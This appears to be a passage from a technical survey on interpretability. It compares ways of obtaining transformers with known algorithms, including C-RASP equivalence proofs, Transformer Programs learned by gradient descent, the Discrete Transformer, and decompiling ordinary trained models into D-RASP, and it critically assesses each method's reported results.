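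A finite proof can cover strings of every length by showing that each new character preserves some relationship. For example, suppose two programs test whether a string of a's and b's has at least as many a's as b's. One checks that `#b` is at most `#a`, and the other checks that the string's length is at most twice `#a`. The length equals `#a + #b` at the start, when all three are 0, and every new character adds 1 to both sides. The equality therefore always holds, so the two programs always agree.

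The checker also helps the search. Given a trusted reference program, Jiang and colleagues look for a smaller equivalent in a loop:

1. The search finds a program that fits the current examples.
2. Kind 2 compares it with the reference.
3. If the two differ, Kind 2 returns a string that shows the difference, and this becomes a new example for the search.
4. The loop ends when Kind 2 proves that the programs are equivalent or when the process reaches its limit.

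A second version works from labelled examples and a partial specification, a program that accepts every permissible string and possibly others. Kind 2 checks that the new program never accepts a string that the specification rejects. Each experiment had a time limit of 300 seconds.

| Goal | Languages solved, out of 18 | Rounds | Search and checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a reference program | 15 | 4–27 | 11–200 seconds |
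| Fit the examples and a partial specification | 11 | 1–11 | 19–298 seconds |

The rounds and times cover only the languages solved. For 11 of the 15 programs that matched a reference, checking took longer than searching. In the failed cases, the search did not find a fully accurate program within the time limit. These cases included brackets nested at most 3 deep and brackets nested at most 12 deep. With a partial specification, the search also failed on ordinary balanced brackets, even though the program above needs only four rules.

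A proof of equivalence covers strings of every length, so it can rule out errors that 1,000 tests would miss. Suppose one program accepts balanced brackets nested to any depth, while another accepts them only up to a depth of 12. The shortest string on which they differ has 13 opening brackets followed by 13 closing ones. TracrBench's checks use lists of at most 10 elements, so no number of such tests could distinguish these programs.

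Such a proof cannot detect errors in the reference, though. Jiang and colleagues describe one of their languages as strings with at least as many a's as b's, but their printed program checks for at most as many a's as b's, so it rejects "aab". Their printed program for strings containing an "a" looks for a "b" instead. These may be misprints, but if such a program served as the reference, the loop would reproduce its error and prove the result equivalent to it.

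No checker can decide whether two C-RASP programs are equivalent in every case. Jiang and colleagues note that it is undecidable whether a C-RASP program recognises a trivial language, such as one that contains no strings. A checker that could always decide equivalence could decide this too, by comparing the program with one that rejects everything. Testing all strings in order of length will eventually reveal any difference between two programs, but a checker may never find a proof that equivalent programs agree. A timeout therefore does not show that the programs differ.

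The proof also covers only the program, and Jiang and colleagues did not turn their programs into transformers. Someone could choose a maximum length and then rewrite the counts for Tracr with `selector_width`, as in the repaired running sum. The compiled model would still need testing, because the proof does not rule out compiler errors.

### How the methods compare

| | GPT-4, in TracrBench | Random generation | Search and proof |
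|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 49 programs | 533,000 to 900,000 programs | 15 languages with a proved match to a reference |
| Readability | Each program has a described task | Often no recognisable task | Small programs for known tasks |
| Variety | Many list operations, mostly in short programs | Many combinations, with much repeated behaviour | Only decisions to accept or reject a string |
| Certainty | 1,000 tests of the code and of the compiled model | Varies; Thurnherr and Riesen used test inputs and Tracr's validator | A proof for every length, but only of the program |

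Random generation is the only one of these methods that has produced enough examples to train a decompiler. Its programs also have no intended task that they could fail to perform, so errors can arise only in the translation into weights. But random programs are a poor choice for testing whether a method gives explanations that people understand. Thurnherr and Riesen say that even their short programs can take a person several minutes to work out, and that it would be wrong to call them human-readable.

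Search gives the strongest guarantee, but someone has to write a reference program or label the examples, and search is already difficult for some small programs. A language model could propose whole C-RASP programs in place of the random changes, and revise them when Kind 2 finds a counterexample.

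## Transformer Programs: learning the code by gradient descent

Gradient descent, which trains ordinary neural networks, can also find programs. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) trained transformers under constraints that ensure every setting of the weights translates exactly into code. They call such a model a Transformer Program. After training, a fixed procedure converts the model into a Python program that gives the same outputs.

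The training data define the task, gradient descent finds an algorithm for it, and the code shows which algorithm it found, so nobody has to write or choose one. This would be an easy way to get ground-truth models if the code also made a good answer key.

### Weights that translate into code

As in Tracr, each categorical variable has its own $k$ dimensions in the residual stream, one for each value it can take. The stream starts with two variables, the tokens and their positions, and each attention head adds one more for its output. A model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads each and no feed-forward layers therefore has $2 + LH$ variables at the end.

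A head reads three variables, one each for its queries, keys and values. A gate makes each choice. It is a list $\pi$ with one number for each of the $m$ available variables, and exactly one of these numbers is 1 while the rest are 0. The gate determines the matrix through which the head reads:

$$W = \begin{bmatrix} \pi_1 I_k \\ \vdots \\ \pi_m I_k \end{bmatrix}$$

Here $I_k$ is the identity matrix, which copies a slot unchanged. If the available variables are the tokens and the positions, the gate (0, 1) copies only the positions.

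A predicate matrix then determines which keys match which queries. It has a row for each query value and a column for each key value, and each row contains a single 1, so every query value matches exactly one key value. The attention scores are

$$S = (x\,W_Q)\,W_{\text{predicate}}\,(x\,W_K)^{T}.$$

The score $S_{ij}$ is 1 if position $j$ holds the value specified for position $i$, and 0 otherwise. The head then copies the value from a single position, which is called hard attention. If several positions match, it uses the one nearest to $i$, treating $i$ itself as the farthest. If none match, it reads the first position, which holds a start marker. The head therefore never averages several categorical values or returns None, which are two sources of error in Tracr.

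Hard attention cannot count, since it finds one match and ignores the others. Friedman and colleagues therefore add a second type of head, which uses the same gates and predicate matrix but adds up a numerical variable $v$ over all the matching positions:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j S_{ij}\,v_j$$

The only numerical variable in the input equals 1 at every position, so a head that reads it returns the number of matches, as `selector_width` does.

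Each feed-forward layer reads two variables and outputs a new categorical one. During training, the layer contains a small neural network. After training, the conversion procedure runs this network on every possible pair of inputs and records the outputs in a lookup table.

As in an ordinary transformer, a final matrix, called the classifier, uses all the variables to score the possible output tokens. Its weights are real numbers, and the code must include them along with the rules for the heads and feed-forward layers.

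### Training with all-or-nothing choices

Gradient descent works in small steps, but a gate has no setting halfway between reading the tokens and reading the positions. Friedman and colleagues get around this with a technique called Gumbel-Softmax. For every choice, the model keeps an adjustable score $z_i$ for each option. At each training step it adds random noise $g_i$ to the scores and converts them into weights:

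$$y_i = \frac{\exp((z_i + g_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp((z_j + g_j)/\tau)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly the weights spread. Suppose three options have scores of 2, 1 and 0 after the noise. At a temperature of 3, their weights are 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23, so the head reads a blend of three variables and gradient descent can shift weight toward those that help. At 0.5, the first option's weight is 0.87, and at 0.01 it is almost exactly 1.

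Friedman and colleagues lowered the temperature from 3.0 to 0.01 over 250 passes through the training data. They applied the same technique to the gates, the rows of the predicate matrices and the choice of position in hard attention. After training, they kept only the highest-scoring option for each choice, which removed any remaining blending. For each configuration, they trained five models from different random starting points and kept the best one.

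### A two-head example

The simplest task uses sequences of alternating letters and digits that end with a letter. If the last letter has appeared before, the model should output the digit that followed it. Otherwise, it should output a token that means "unknown". For "a1b2b2a", the right answer is 1. The model has two layers with one head each and no feed-forward layers.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
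|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 | a |
| First head copies | – | start | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 |
| Second head copies, at letters | – | start | – | start | – | 2 | – | 1 |

The first head uses positions as both queries and keys, and copies the previous token. The second head uses the current token as its query and the first head's output as its key. At position 7, it therefore attends to position 2, which comes straight after an earlier "a", and copies the 1 stored there. At positions 1 and 3 the letter is new and nothing matches, so the head defaults to the start marker, which the classifier can map to "unknown". Interpretability researchers had already described this pair of heads, known as an induction circuit, in ordinary transformers.

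The trained model made no errors on the test set. Finding it by trial and error would have been hopeless, because the two heads together have about $2 \times 10^{22}$ possible settings. The first head's three gates each choose between two variables, and its predicate matrix can match ten query values to ten key values in $10^{10}$ ways. The second head has more settings because it can choose among three variables.

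Even this small program isn't quite what a person would write. A programmer would state the first head's rule once, as "read the position before this one". The learned code lists the rule position by position, and it has position 9 read position 0 instead of position 8. Training didn't correct this mistake because it has no effect on the answers: position 9 is the last in the sequence, so no later position uses what it copied.

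### Results on small tasks and on real text

Friedman and colleagues then trained programs for the seven tasks in the original RASP paper, a narrow set of exercises in ordering, counting and matching brackets. They tried several model sizes for each task and reported the best result. Their accuracy figures give the percentage of individual positions that were correct, not the percentage of outputs that were correct throughout.

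| Task | Output | Longest input | Accuracy | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | The tokens in reverse order | 8 | 99.79% | 713 |
| Histogram | How often each token occurs | 8 | 100% | 160 |
| Double histogram | For each token, how many distinct tokens occur equally often | 8 | 98.40% | 423 |
| Sort | The tokens in order | 8 | 99.83% | 635 |
| Most frequent | The distinct tokens, most common first | 8 | 75.69% | 666 |
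| Brackets, one type | Whether the string so far is balanced, could still be completed, or is invalid | 16 | 99.30% | 892 |
| Brackets, two types | The same | 16 | 99.09% | 733 |

The line counts include a few basic library functions and reflect the programs' length after an automatic step that merges identical branches and deletes unreachable ones. Before this step, the program for one type of bracket had 9,975 lines.

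The method did much worse on larger inputs. With 16 possible tokens and up to 16 positions, its accuracy was more than 50 percentage points below a standard transformer's in the worst case. Standard transformers were also more accurate on most tasks at smaller sizes. The two histogram tasks were exceptions, possibly because Transformer Programs have counting heads built in.

When Friedman and colleagues removed all numerical variables, accuracy on double histogram fell to 55.89%, but both bracket tasks stayed above 99%. The natural way to check brackets is to count those still open, so these models must have used another method. In the code of a model for two types of bracket, they found a head that copies the previous token, a lookup table that detects mismatched neighbours such as "(}", and a second head that passes the result to later positions. This rule correctly rejects mismatched neighbours,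 but it misses mismatches between brackets that are not next to each other.

They also trained programs to find the names of people, places and organisations in news articles. The programs represented each word with four learned variables, each with 32 possible values. The program reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 76.1, compared with 70.5 for a standard transformer and 66.2 for a baseline that gives each word its most common label. The program and the standard transformer started from the same pretrained word vectors but were otherwise trained from scratch, so the comparison does not cover large pretrained models.

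Part of this program makes sense when you read it. One head copies a variable from the previous word, and the classifier raises the score for "location" if that variable has a certain value. The words with this value include "at" and "In", which often come before place names, but also "Saturday" and "match". A reader can see from the code exactly how the program uses the value, but still has to guess what the value represents.

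On four text-classification tasks, the programs scored within three points of standard transformers. Three of these tasks hardly need attention. On movie reviews, for example, the program classified 77.9% correctly and a model based only on which words occur got 77.8%. The exception was sorting questions by topic, where the program scored 85.6% and the word-based model 74.8%.

### A sorting program that nobody would write

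To see how the programs worked, Friedman and colleagues examined a smaller sorting model with two layers and four heads per layer. It was more than 99% accurate. Its code had about 300 lines, not counting the classifier's weights. One of the first-layer heads follows these rules:

| Output position | Token the head looks for |
|---|---|
| 0 (start marker) | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 3 to 6 | 4 |
| 7 (end marker, in a full-length input) | 0 |

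If the head finds a 1, the classifier raises the score for outputting 1 at positions 1 and 2. If it finds a 4, the classifier raises the score for 4 at positions 3 to 6. This is a sensible guess because the digits run from 0 to 4, so a 1 usually comes early in a sorted list and a 4 usually comes late. But it can be wrong, as in the sorted list [0, 0, 0, 1], where the 1 is at position 4. The model gets such cases right only if evidence from other heads outweighs the evidence from this one.

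RASP's four-line sorting program uses one selector to count the elements smaller than each element. A Transformer Program can't do this in a single head, because its predicate matrix lets each query value match only one key value. To count the elements smaller than 4, it would need four counting heads, one each for 0, 1, 2 and 3, and feed-forward layers to add the counts.

Rules of thumb can work here because the task is so small. Two of the eight positions hold markers, which leaves at most six digits with five possible values each, or 19,530 possible lists. Friedman and colleagues report using 16,000 training examples per task, which would cover about four fifths of them. They also report 20,000 distinct examples per task, more than exist for this one, so the actual set must have been smaller. High accuracy on the remaining lists is weak evidence that a model has learned a general way to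 sort.

The code also has no rule for a ninth position. *Learning Transformer Programs even better*, a student project by Oosterlaar, Beekman and colleagues, trained programs on short inputs and tested them on longer ones. On most tasks, accuracy was well below the training level. The histogram task was an exception, probably because counting a token's copies doesn't require positions.

Oosterlaar and colleagues also found that a single layer was enough to sort these lists with 100% accuracy. The four-line RASP program needs two layers, so their model must have used another method. The smaller sorting transformers of Weiss and colleagues apparently did too.

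#### Exact, but hard to read

The 300-line program still gives exact answers to questions about single components. It specifies which variables a head reads, which position it selects for any input and what it copies. If an automated tool described the head above as finding the smallest number, the code would show that the description was wrong.

The learned program is a poor answer key for questions about the algorithm as a whole, because the only complete answer is the entire program. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that programs for complex tasks are better understood as collections of separate features than as one algorithm, but add that a programmer can still trace the flow of information with ordinary debugging tools. Oosterlaar and colleagues found the sorting program hard to understand, though they note that they had little experience with RASP.

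In circuit discovery, the correct circuit is harder to define for a Transformer Program than for a program compiled by Tracr. A Tracr program ends in a single output variable, so each component either feeds into it or doesn't. A Transformer Program's classifier adds up evidence from every variable. A head may matter a lot, a little or only for rare inputs, so someone has to decide how much influence a head needs to count as part of the circuit. The weights of a Transformer Program are also about as artificial as Tracr's.

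### Why training misses the short programs

Friedman and colleagues argue that the main obstacle is optimisation: good programs often exist within the constraints, but training fails to find them. Their evidence comes from the reversal task with 16 tokens and 16 positions. A short program solves it at any length:

1. The first head finds the end marker and copies its position, which gives the length.
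2. A feed-forward layer subtracts the current position from the length.
3. The second head reads the token at the resulting position.

Friedman and colleagues set some parts of a two-layer model to this solution by hand, then trained it to see whether it would learn the rest. The feed-forward function and the classifier always started with random values.

| Other parts that started at random | Accuracy in three runs |
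|---|---|
| None | 99.9%, 99.9%, 80.8% |
| What the feed-forward layer reads | 95.1%, 94.1%, 95.3% |
| First head's predicate matrix | 99.1%, 83.9%, 78.2% |
| First head's gates | 35.5%, 44.1%, 41.8% |
| Second head's predicate matrix | 37.9%, 40.3%, 18.5% |
| Second head's gates | 17.1%, 13.7%, 20.2% |
| All of them | 23.2%, 23.6%, 24.1% |

The constraints allow a good solution, since training kept it when most of the parts were in place. Learning subtraction was not the problem either. The model usually failed when it had to learn what the heads should read or how the second head should match. These choices depend on each other, because the second head can't use the target positions until the first layer computes them, and computing them doesn't help until the second head reads them.

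Friedman and colleagues conclude that the model fails if even one part of either head starts at random. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because one run learned the first head's predicate matrix and reached 99.1%.

*Modular Counts, Smarter Programs*, by Menon and Beloglazov, provides some further support. They gave the model a running tally of how often each token had occurred so far, and accuracy on double histogram with 16 tokens and 16 positions rose from 50.89% to 98.14%. Counting heads can already collect similar information, so the original model probably had trouble learning to use them. But they used the same random starting point for all their models, and results on this task vary a lot between runs.

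Expressiveness matters too, although it may affect a program's length more than its accuracy. When Friedman and colleagues let each query value match several key values, which makes "less than" comparisons possible, accuracy was similar but the programs were harder to understand. Hard attention also rules out some computations that ordinary attention can perform.

### Adaptive Transformer Programs

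Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025), in *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, tried to make the programs both more accurate and shorter. They made three changes.

The first affects training. Softmax always gives every option some weight, so Lai-Dang and colleagues gradually replace it with sparsemax, which can reduce an option's weight to exactly zero. For scores of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.1, softmax gives weights of 0.46, 0.38 and 0.15, while sparsemax gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0. As the temperature falls from $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$, the mixture shifts from one to the other:

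$$y = (1-\alpha)\,y_{\text{soft}} + \alpha\,y_{\text{sparse}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\tau_1 - \tau}{\tau_1 - \tau_2}.$$

The second change combines the original attention pattern with one based on continuous scores:

$$A = g\,A_{\text{cat}} + (1-g)\,A_{\text{score}}$$

A small network sets the gate $g$ according to how far the original pattern is from a reference pattern. This is meant to make the head rely on the continuous scores when it is unclear which position to read. The third change adds positional information to the numbers that counting heads sum.

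Lai-Dang and colleagues report shorter programs on every task they tried. The largest reduction was for classifying questions by topic, where the program shrank from 5,520 lines to 827 and accuracy fell from 84.2% to 83.6%. On recognizing named entities, the F1 score was 75.1, compared with 75.8 for their version of the original method. They count branches and function calls instead of printed lines, so their totals are not comparable with those of Friedman and colleagues.

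#### An unusually low baseline

Lai-Dang and colleagues' largest gain in accuracy was on double histogram, from 66.78% to 91.81%. But Friedman and colleagues had reported 98.40% for the original method on this task. Lai-Dang and colleagues do not explain why their baseline is so much lower.

They list 10,000 training examples, fewer than in the original study, but this is unlikely to be the reason. Sochirca, Pocheva and colleagues reran the original code in another student project, *Reproduction Blog*, and got 64.11%. When they varied the dataset size from 5,000 to 100,000 examples, accuracy stayed between 63% and 68%. Oosterlaar and colleagues trained five models and kept the best, as Friedman and colleagues had done, and got 99.67%.

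| Source and method | Double histogram | Most frequent |
|---|---|---|
| Friedman and colleagues, original, best of five | 98.40% | 75.69% |
| Oosterlaar and colleagues, original, best of five | 99.67% | 82.39% |
| Sochirca and colleagues, original | 64.11% | 82.07% |
| Lai-Dang and colleagues, original | 66.78% | 76.44% |
| Lai-Dang and colleagues, adaptive | 91.81% | 80.80% |

The most likely explanation is that training on double histogram often gets stuck at around 65% but sometimes finds a nearly perfect program. Keeping only the best of five models hides the failures. Lai-Dang and colleagues do not mention selecting among several runs, so their baseline may be a run that got stuck. The adaptive method may get stuck less often, but showing this would take many runs of both methods. On the most-frequent task, both student teams got better results with the original method than Lai-Dang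 and colleagues did with the adaptive one.

The same uncertainty affects their test of which change helped most. They tried every combination of the changes on the most-frequent task, and accuracy ranged from 73.61% to 80.80%. Published results for the unmodified method on this task already differ by more than six points.

#### Shorter code may be less exact

A lower line count doesn't necessarily make a program easier to understand. To illustrate their improvement, Lai-Dang and colleagues print one head's rules from a double-histogram program. In the adaptive version, positions 0, 3 and 4 share a rule that makes them attend to position 7. This takes fewer lines than separate rules, but there is no obvious reason for position 3 to attend to position 7, since the task's answer doesn't depend on token order.

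The second and third changes may also break the exact match between model and code. The original code matches the model exactly because each head selects one position or counts matches, and each lookup table has a finite list of inputs. A head that mixes two attention patterns no longer makes a single selection. Adding position information can produce fractional values, and Friedman and colleagues had warned that arbitrary numerical variables might make it impossible to list every input to a feed-forward layer.

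The example code that Lai-Dang and colleagues print contains only the matching rules, without the gate or the continuous scores. According to their formulas, the reference pattern is almost identical to the head's own pattern by the end of training. The gate then receives nearly the same input every time, so its output is roughly constant. Unless that constant is 1, the continuous scores still influence the model, and the printed code would describe a slightly different computation.

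### The Discrete Transformer

In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) aimed for short formulas instead of long lists of rules. Each variable in their architecture, the Discrete Transformer, is a single number, so the residual stream at every position is a list of numbers. As in Transformer Programs, gates that become all-or-nothing during training select each component's inputs, and the component appends its output to the list.

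Each attention head selects one position and copies a number from it unchanged. All the arithmetic happens in small neural networks, each of which normally reads two numbers and returns one, and in the last step, which computes a weighted sum of the whole list.

Zhang and colleagues then convert each part of the trained model separately:

1. For each head, they test two hypotheses: that it always reads from a fixed distance back, or that it picks the largest or smallest number among the most recent few.
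2. For each small network, they record inputs and outputs and run symbolic regression, an automated search for a short formula that fits them.
3. They start from the final sum, ignore variables with tiny weights, and replace each remaining variable with its rule or formula until only the original inputs are left.

One of their tasks is to output 1 if exactly one of the last two bits is 1. If $x$ is the current bit and $p$ the previous one, the heads copy $p$ and the extracted program computes

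$$v = 3.57\,(p - 0.41)(x - 0.41) - 0.61,$$
$$\text{output} = -0.56\,v + 0.17\,x + 0.17\,p.$$

Two heads both copy $p$, and the formula above combines their weights. It multiplies out to about $0.99x + 0.99p - 2.00xp + 0.01$. Zhang and colleagues simplify it to $x + p - 2xp$, which gives exactly 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four possible pairs of bits. The printed coefficients, rounded to two decimals, give about 0.01, 1.00, 1.00 and −0.01.

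This reverses the trade-off in Transformer Programs. The simplified formula is easy to read, but it only approximates what the model computes. Zhang and colleagues likewise say that the earlier methods translate the model's computation faithfully, while theirs recovers a more abstract program.

#### What it solved

Zhang and colleagues took most of their tasks from the benchmark for MIPS, an earlier system that extracts programs from recurrent networks. They left out tasks that their formulas could not express, such as recognising palindromes. The extracted programs were 100% accurate after rounding on 20 of the 24 tasks with whole-number answers, while MIPS had solved 21 of the 24.

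| Task not fully solved | Accuracy of the extracted program |
|---|---|
| Binary addition | 99% |
| Balanced brackets | 98% |
| Binary division by 3 | 67% |
| Motion in a magnetic field | 2% |

They also extracted programs for five tasks with fractional values, including a moving average and a damped oscillator, which MIPS could not handle. The typical error was below 0.01 on all five.

Some tasks are easier than their names suggest. For a running sum, the model receives ten numbers followed by the correct totals so far, and has to predict the next total. It only needs to add the latest total to the next input number, which the extracted program finds by looking nine places back. This only works because the input always has ten numbers.

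The two hypotheses about attention also limit what the method can extract. Zhang and colleagues found heads that matched neither hypothesis, but in the cases they describe, the final answer did not depend on those heads. They had to add new hypotheses by hand for two extra tasks, looking up a value by its key and averaging everything so far. They also acknowledge that tasks combining information from many positions may need more layers as the input grows, because each head fetches only one number.

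#### Two algorithms for one task

The Discrete Transformer may be most useful to a library because researchers can influence which algorithm it learns. To find the larger of the last two numbers, the model usually copied the previous number and compared the two with arithmetic. When Zhang and colleagues removed the small networks, the model instead used an attention head that selects the larger number directly.

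In another task, the model simulates a spring. The usual rule is $y_t = y_{t-1} - y_{t-2} + x_t$, where $y$ is the output and $x$ the input. When Zhang and colleagues hid the last two outputs, the model learned $y_t = -y_{t-3} + x_t + x_{t-1}$ instead. Substituting the usual rule for $y_{t-1}$ gives the same equation, so both models produce the same sequence but use different earlier values. Pairs like this could test whether an interpretability method identifies the algorithm a model uses, rather than another that fits its outputs.

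A program's length also depends on the size of the model. A model with four layers, each with four heads and four small networks, gave a 78-line program for adding the last two numbers, partly because several heads copied the same number. A small penalty on the weights in the final sum cut the program to 22 lines and kept the error low. Friedman and colleagues had suggested steering training towards simpler programs.

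All three methods require a transformer designed for extraction, whereas Huang and colleagues recover programs from ordinary trained transformers, in a dialect called D-RASP.

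## Programs recovered from ordinary trained transformers

The ground-truth models described so far got their programs from the people who built them or from an architecture designed to be readable, so they can't show whether ordinary training produces similar programs. If it doesn't, a method could do well on every library and still fail on the models it was meant for. Huang and colleagues tested this by training small transformers in the standard way and trying to rewrite each one as a short RASP program. Earlier decompilers were trained on models compiled by Tracr or on closely related models.

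They expected to recover programs only from models with length generalisation, which still give correct answers on inputs longer than any they saw in training. Researchers had conjectured that this happens when a task has a short RASP program. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) gives a theoretical guarantee of length generalisation for tasks that C-RASP can express. In experiments in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026), accuracy on longer inputs stayed high for languages inside C-RASP and fell for languages outside it. But these experiments measure only what models output, so a model could handle long inputs without running the short program.

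### Rewriting a transformer as code

Huang and colleagues' dialect, D-RASP, has the same basic operations as RASP but works with real numbers. Its `select` gives each pair of positions a score instead of true or false. Its `aggregate` turns the scores into weights with softmax and averages over the current and earlier positions, as GPT-2 does. D-RASP also has `project`, which turns a variable into scores for the possible output tokens.

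To see how the rewriting works, take the first attention layer. The vector at position $i$ is $E t_i + P p_i$. Here $t_i$ is a list with a 1 for the current token and 0 for every other token, $p_i$ does the same for the position, and $E$ and $P$ are learned matrices. The attention score between positions $i$ and $j$ is

$$(E t_i + P p_i)^T\, W_{QK}\, (E t_j + P p_j).$$

Multiplying this out gives four terms, and each becomes a `select` operation. One of them is $t_i^T (E^T W_{QK} E)\, t_j$. The matrix in brackets is indexed by tokens rather than by dimensions of the residual stream, so a reader can look up how strongly "a" attends to "b". Zhang and colleagues designed the Discrete Transformer because ordinary transformers store features in overlapping directions, which makes it hard to extract code. Multiplying the matrices together avoids much of this problem.

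Layer normalisation, however, stops the terms from separating, because it divides each vector by its own standard deviation, which depends on everything in the vector. Huang and colleagues therefore replace the divisor with a learned constant. The D-RASP program is an exact translation if this replacement doesn't change the model's outputs, but decompilation fails if it changes them too much.

The exact program can run to millions of lines. In a model with four heads per layer, each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, because the heads add four new versions of every variable and splitting the feed-forward layer into separate functions doubles the total. The two original variables become 20 after one layer and 2,000 after three. Each of the four heads in the fourth layer then needs a `select` for every pair of variables, for a total of 4 × 2,000², or 16 million. For the task of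 finding the most frequent character in a string, the program had 56 lines for a one-layer model and 16,201,616 for a four-layer model.

### From 16 million lines to three

Huang and colleagues shorten the program by causal intervention. They attach an adjustable gate to each connection and train the gates to remove as many connections as possible while keeping the outputs close to the original model's. A learned constant replaces each removed input. They prune whole components first, then paths through the remaining components, and finally individual `select` operations, so they never have to write out all 16 million lines.

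They choose the shortest program that agrees with the model on at least 90% of inputs. To agree on an input, the program must make the same prediction as the model at every position that counted during training. They then try to replace the learned matrices with named primitives, such as "same token" or "previous position". If no primitive fits a matrix, they push its entries towards zero and whole numbers to make it easier to read.

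Both models for the most-frequent task shrank to the same three lines, shown here in simplified notation:

```
freq   = aggregate(all positions, tokens)
scores = project(freq, same token)
output = softmax(scores)
```

For the string "o b r o", with a marker at each end, `freq` is 1/3 for "o" and 1/6 for each of "b" and "r". The next line uses these shares as scores and ignores the markers, so the model outputs "o".

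Tracr, the libraries' compiler, cannot average different categorical values, so a Tracr version would have to count each character separately. The solution learned through ordinary training is therefore shorter than Tracr allows.

### Which models decompiled

The models had one, two or four layers and trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens. Huang and colleagues tested them on inputs of up to 150 tokens and, for each task, kept the model that did best on long inputs. In the table below, a model counts as length-generalising if it was at least 90% accurate on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens.

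| Type of task | Length-generalised | Of these, decompiled | Did not length-generalise | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The algorithmic tasks include sorting, counting and copying. The three failures were copying strings with many repeats, deciding whether the number of 1s is even, and binary addition. For the formal languages, the model had to predict at each position which symbols could come next.

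Three of the nine programs successfully recovered for formal languages use no attention heads, so they provide little evidence about attention. The program for strings made only of 1s is a constant, and the programs for two other languages look up the current symbol in a table of permitted next symbols. The other six each use at least one attention head.

#### Copying

To copy a string in which no token repeats, the model learned an induction circuit, like the two-head Transformer Program in the previous section. Suppose the input is 14, 23, 6 and the model has just written 14. The first head has stored 14 at the position of the 23, so the second head finds that position and the model writes 23. After the 6, no ordinary token is left to copy, and the model writes the end marker because of a constant that favours it.

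A harder version allows repeated tokens but no repeated pairs of neighbours. Huang and colleagues extracted two different programs from the same training run on this version. At step 3,300, the model added two sets of scores, one for matching the current token and one for matching the token before it, so a position that matched both scored highest. By the end of training, a feed-forward layer was combining three consecutive tokens into one variable with more than 4,000 possible values. The model was almost perfectly accurate at both points, so an observer could not have detected the change in algorithm from its outputs.

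#### Matching brackets

For brackets nested at most four deep, the program has four lines:

```
freq    = aggregate(all positions, tokens)
allowed = element_wise(freq)
scores  = project(allowed, same token)
output  = sigmoid(scores)
```

The last line turns each score into a separate yes-or-no answer, because several symbols may be allowed at once. After the start marker and the brackets "(()", `freq` is 1/4 for the marker, 1/2 for opening brackets and 1/4 for closing ones. The marker occurs exactly once, so its frequency is the amount that one token contributes. The frequency of opening brackets is 1/4 higher than that of closing ones, so one bracket is still open. The second line allows another opening bracket if fewer than four are open, a closing bracket if any are open, and the end of the string if none are. RASP's `selector_width` uses a start marker in much the same way.

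No primitive matched the second line, though. Huang and colleagues worked out its rules from the inputs and outputs of a learned function, so this part of the program is their interpretation of a small neural network.

The program recovered from the model for brackets nested up to 12 deep is messier. It has 14 lines, and one of its learned functions wrongly counts against an opening bracket at the start of a string, though a second function outweighs it. A person writing a program for a library would have no reason to include an error and its correction.

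#### Sorting

The trained sorting model writes its answer one number at a time, so it only needs to find the next one. After writing 9, it gives the most weight to input numbers slightly larger than 9, and a feed-forward layer selects the one with the most weight. This takes one attention layer, whereas RASP's counting method takes two. Part of the difference comes from the task's format, since RASP computes every output position at once.

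#### How readable the programs are

Huang and colleagues could replace only 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the feed-forward operations with primitives. A person has to interpret the rest from heatmaps and sample inputs. After these replacements, average agreement with the models was 95%, but some programs became less faithful. For one program that counts from one number to another, agreement fell from 94% to 86%, below the threshold for accepting a program.

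### Does failure mean that there is no program?

Huang and colleagues attribute most decompilation failures to the models themselves. They argue that a model that doesn't length-generalise probably relies on tangled heuristics that no short program can describe, so a decompiler should fail on it. Their main comparison on algorithmic tasks supports this. It covers 31 models, including different architectures and partly trained versions, and decompilation succeeded on every model that length-generalised and on none of the others.

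The test partly determines the outcome of this comparison, however, because a program has to match the model on inputs of up to 150 tokens. If the model breaks down after 50, the program must reproduce its errors. Huang and colleagues checked this with six models that were nearly perfect on short inputs and failed on long ones. When they required agreement only up to 50 tokens, they could decompile three of the six, so those three models did contain a program for short inputs.

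Other failures aren't informative because the model never learned the task. The addition model, for example, got only 50% of inputs right even at the lengths it was trained on.

The five formal languages whose models length-generalised but didn't decompile are harder to explain. All five models were 100% accurate at every length tested. One of them handles brackets nested at most three deep, although the method worked for depths of two, four and 12. The method failed on this model because its outputs changed when a constant replaced the divisor in layer normalisation. Program length can't have been the problem, because the four-line program above would solve this task if its limit were changed from four to three. Even Huang and colleagues' example of a full translation for a model of this size, with one layer and one head, has only 13 lines.

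This model may use layer normalisation to compute its answer, in which case D-RASP leaves out part of its algorithm. Or it may run something close to the short program in a form that the method can't simplify. The published results don't show which explanation is correct.

There is a theoretical explanation for another of the five, the language of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which the last symbol other than 2 is a 0. C-RASP cannot express this language, and *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) uses that limit to explain why transformers keep making occasional errors on an equivalent task. Huang and colleagues suggest their model scored 100% because the test strings were not chosen to be hard.

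The link between length generalisation and decompilation is also weaker across repeated training runs. Huang and colleagues trained ten models for each algorithmic task, changing only the random seed.

| Task | Length-generalised, out of 10 | Decompiled, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent character | 10 | 10 |
| Majority of 0s and 1s | 10 | 10 |
| Three interleaved majorities | 0 | 2 |
| Counting from one number to another | 1 | 1 |
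| Sorting | 10 | 10 |
| Copying, no repeated pairs | 10 | 7 |
| Copying, no repeated tokens | 7 | 7 |
| Reversing, no repeated tokens | 8 | 9 |

Generalisation and decompilability are strongly related overall, but at least three models generalised without being decompilable, and at least three others were decompilable but did not generalise.

A successful decompilation is much better evidence than a failed one, because anyone can run the extracted program and compare it with the model. Researchers could measure how often the method misses a program by applying it to ground-truth models with layer normalisation. If it failed on a model with a known short program, the method would clearly be at fault.

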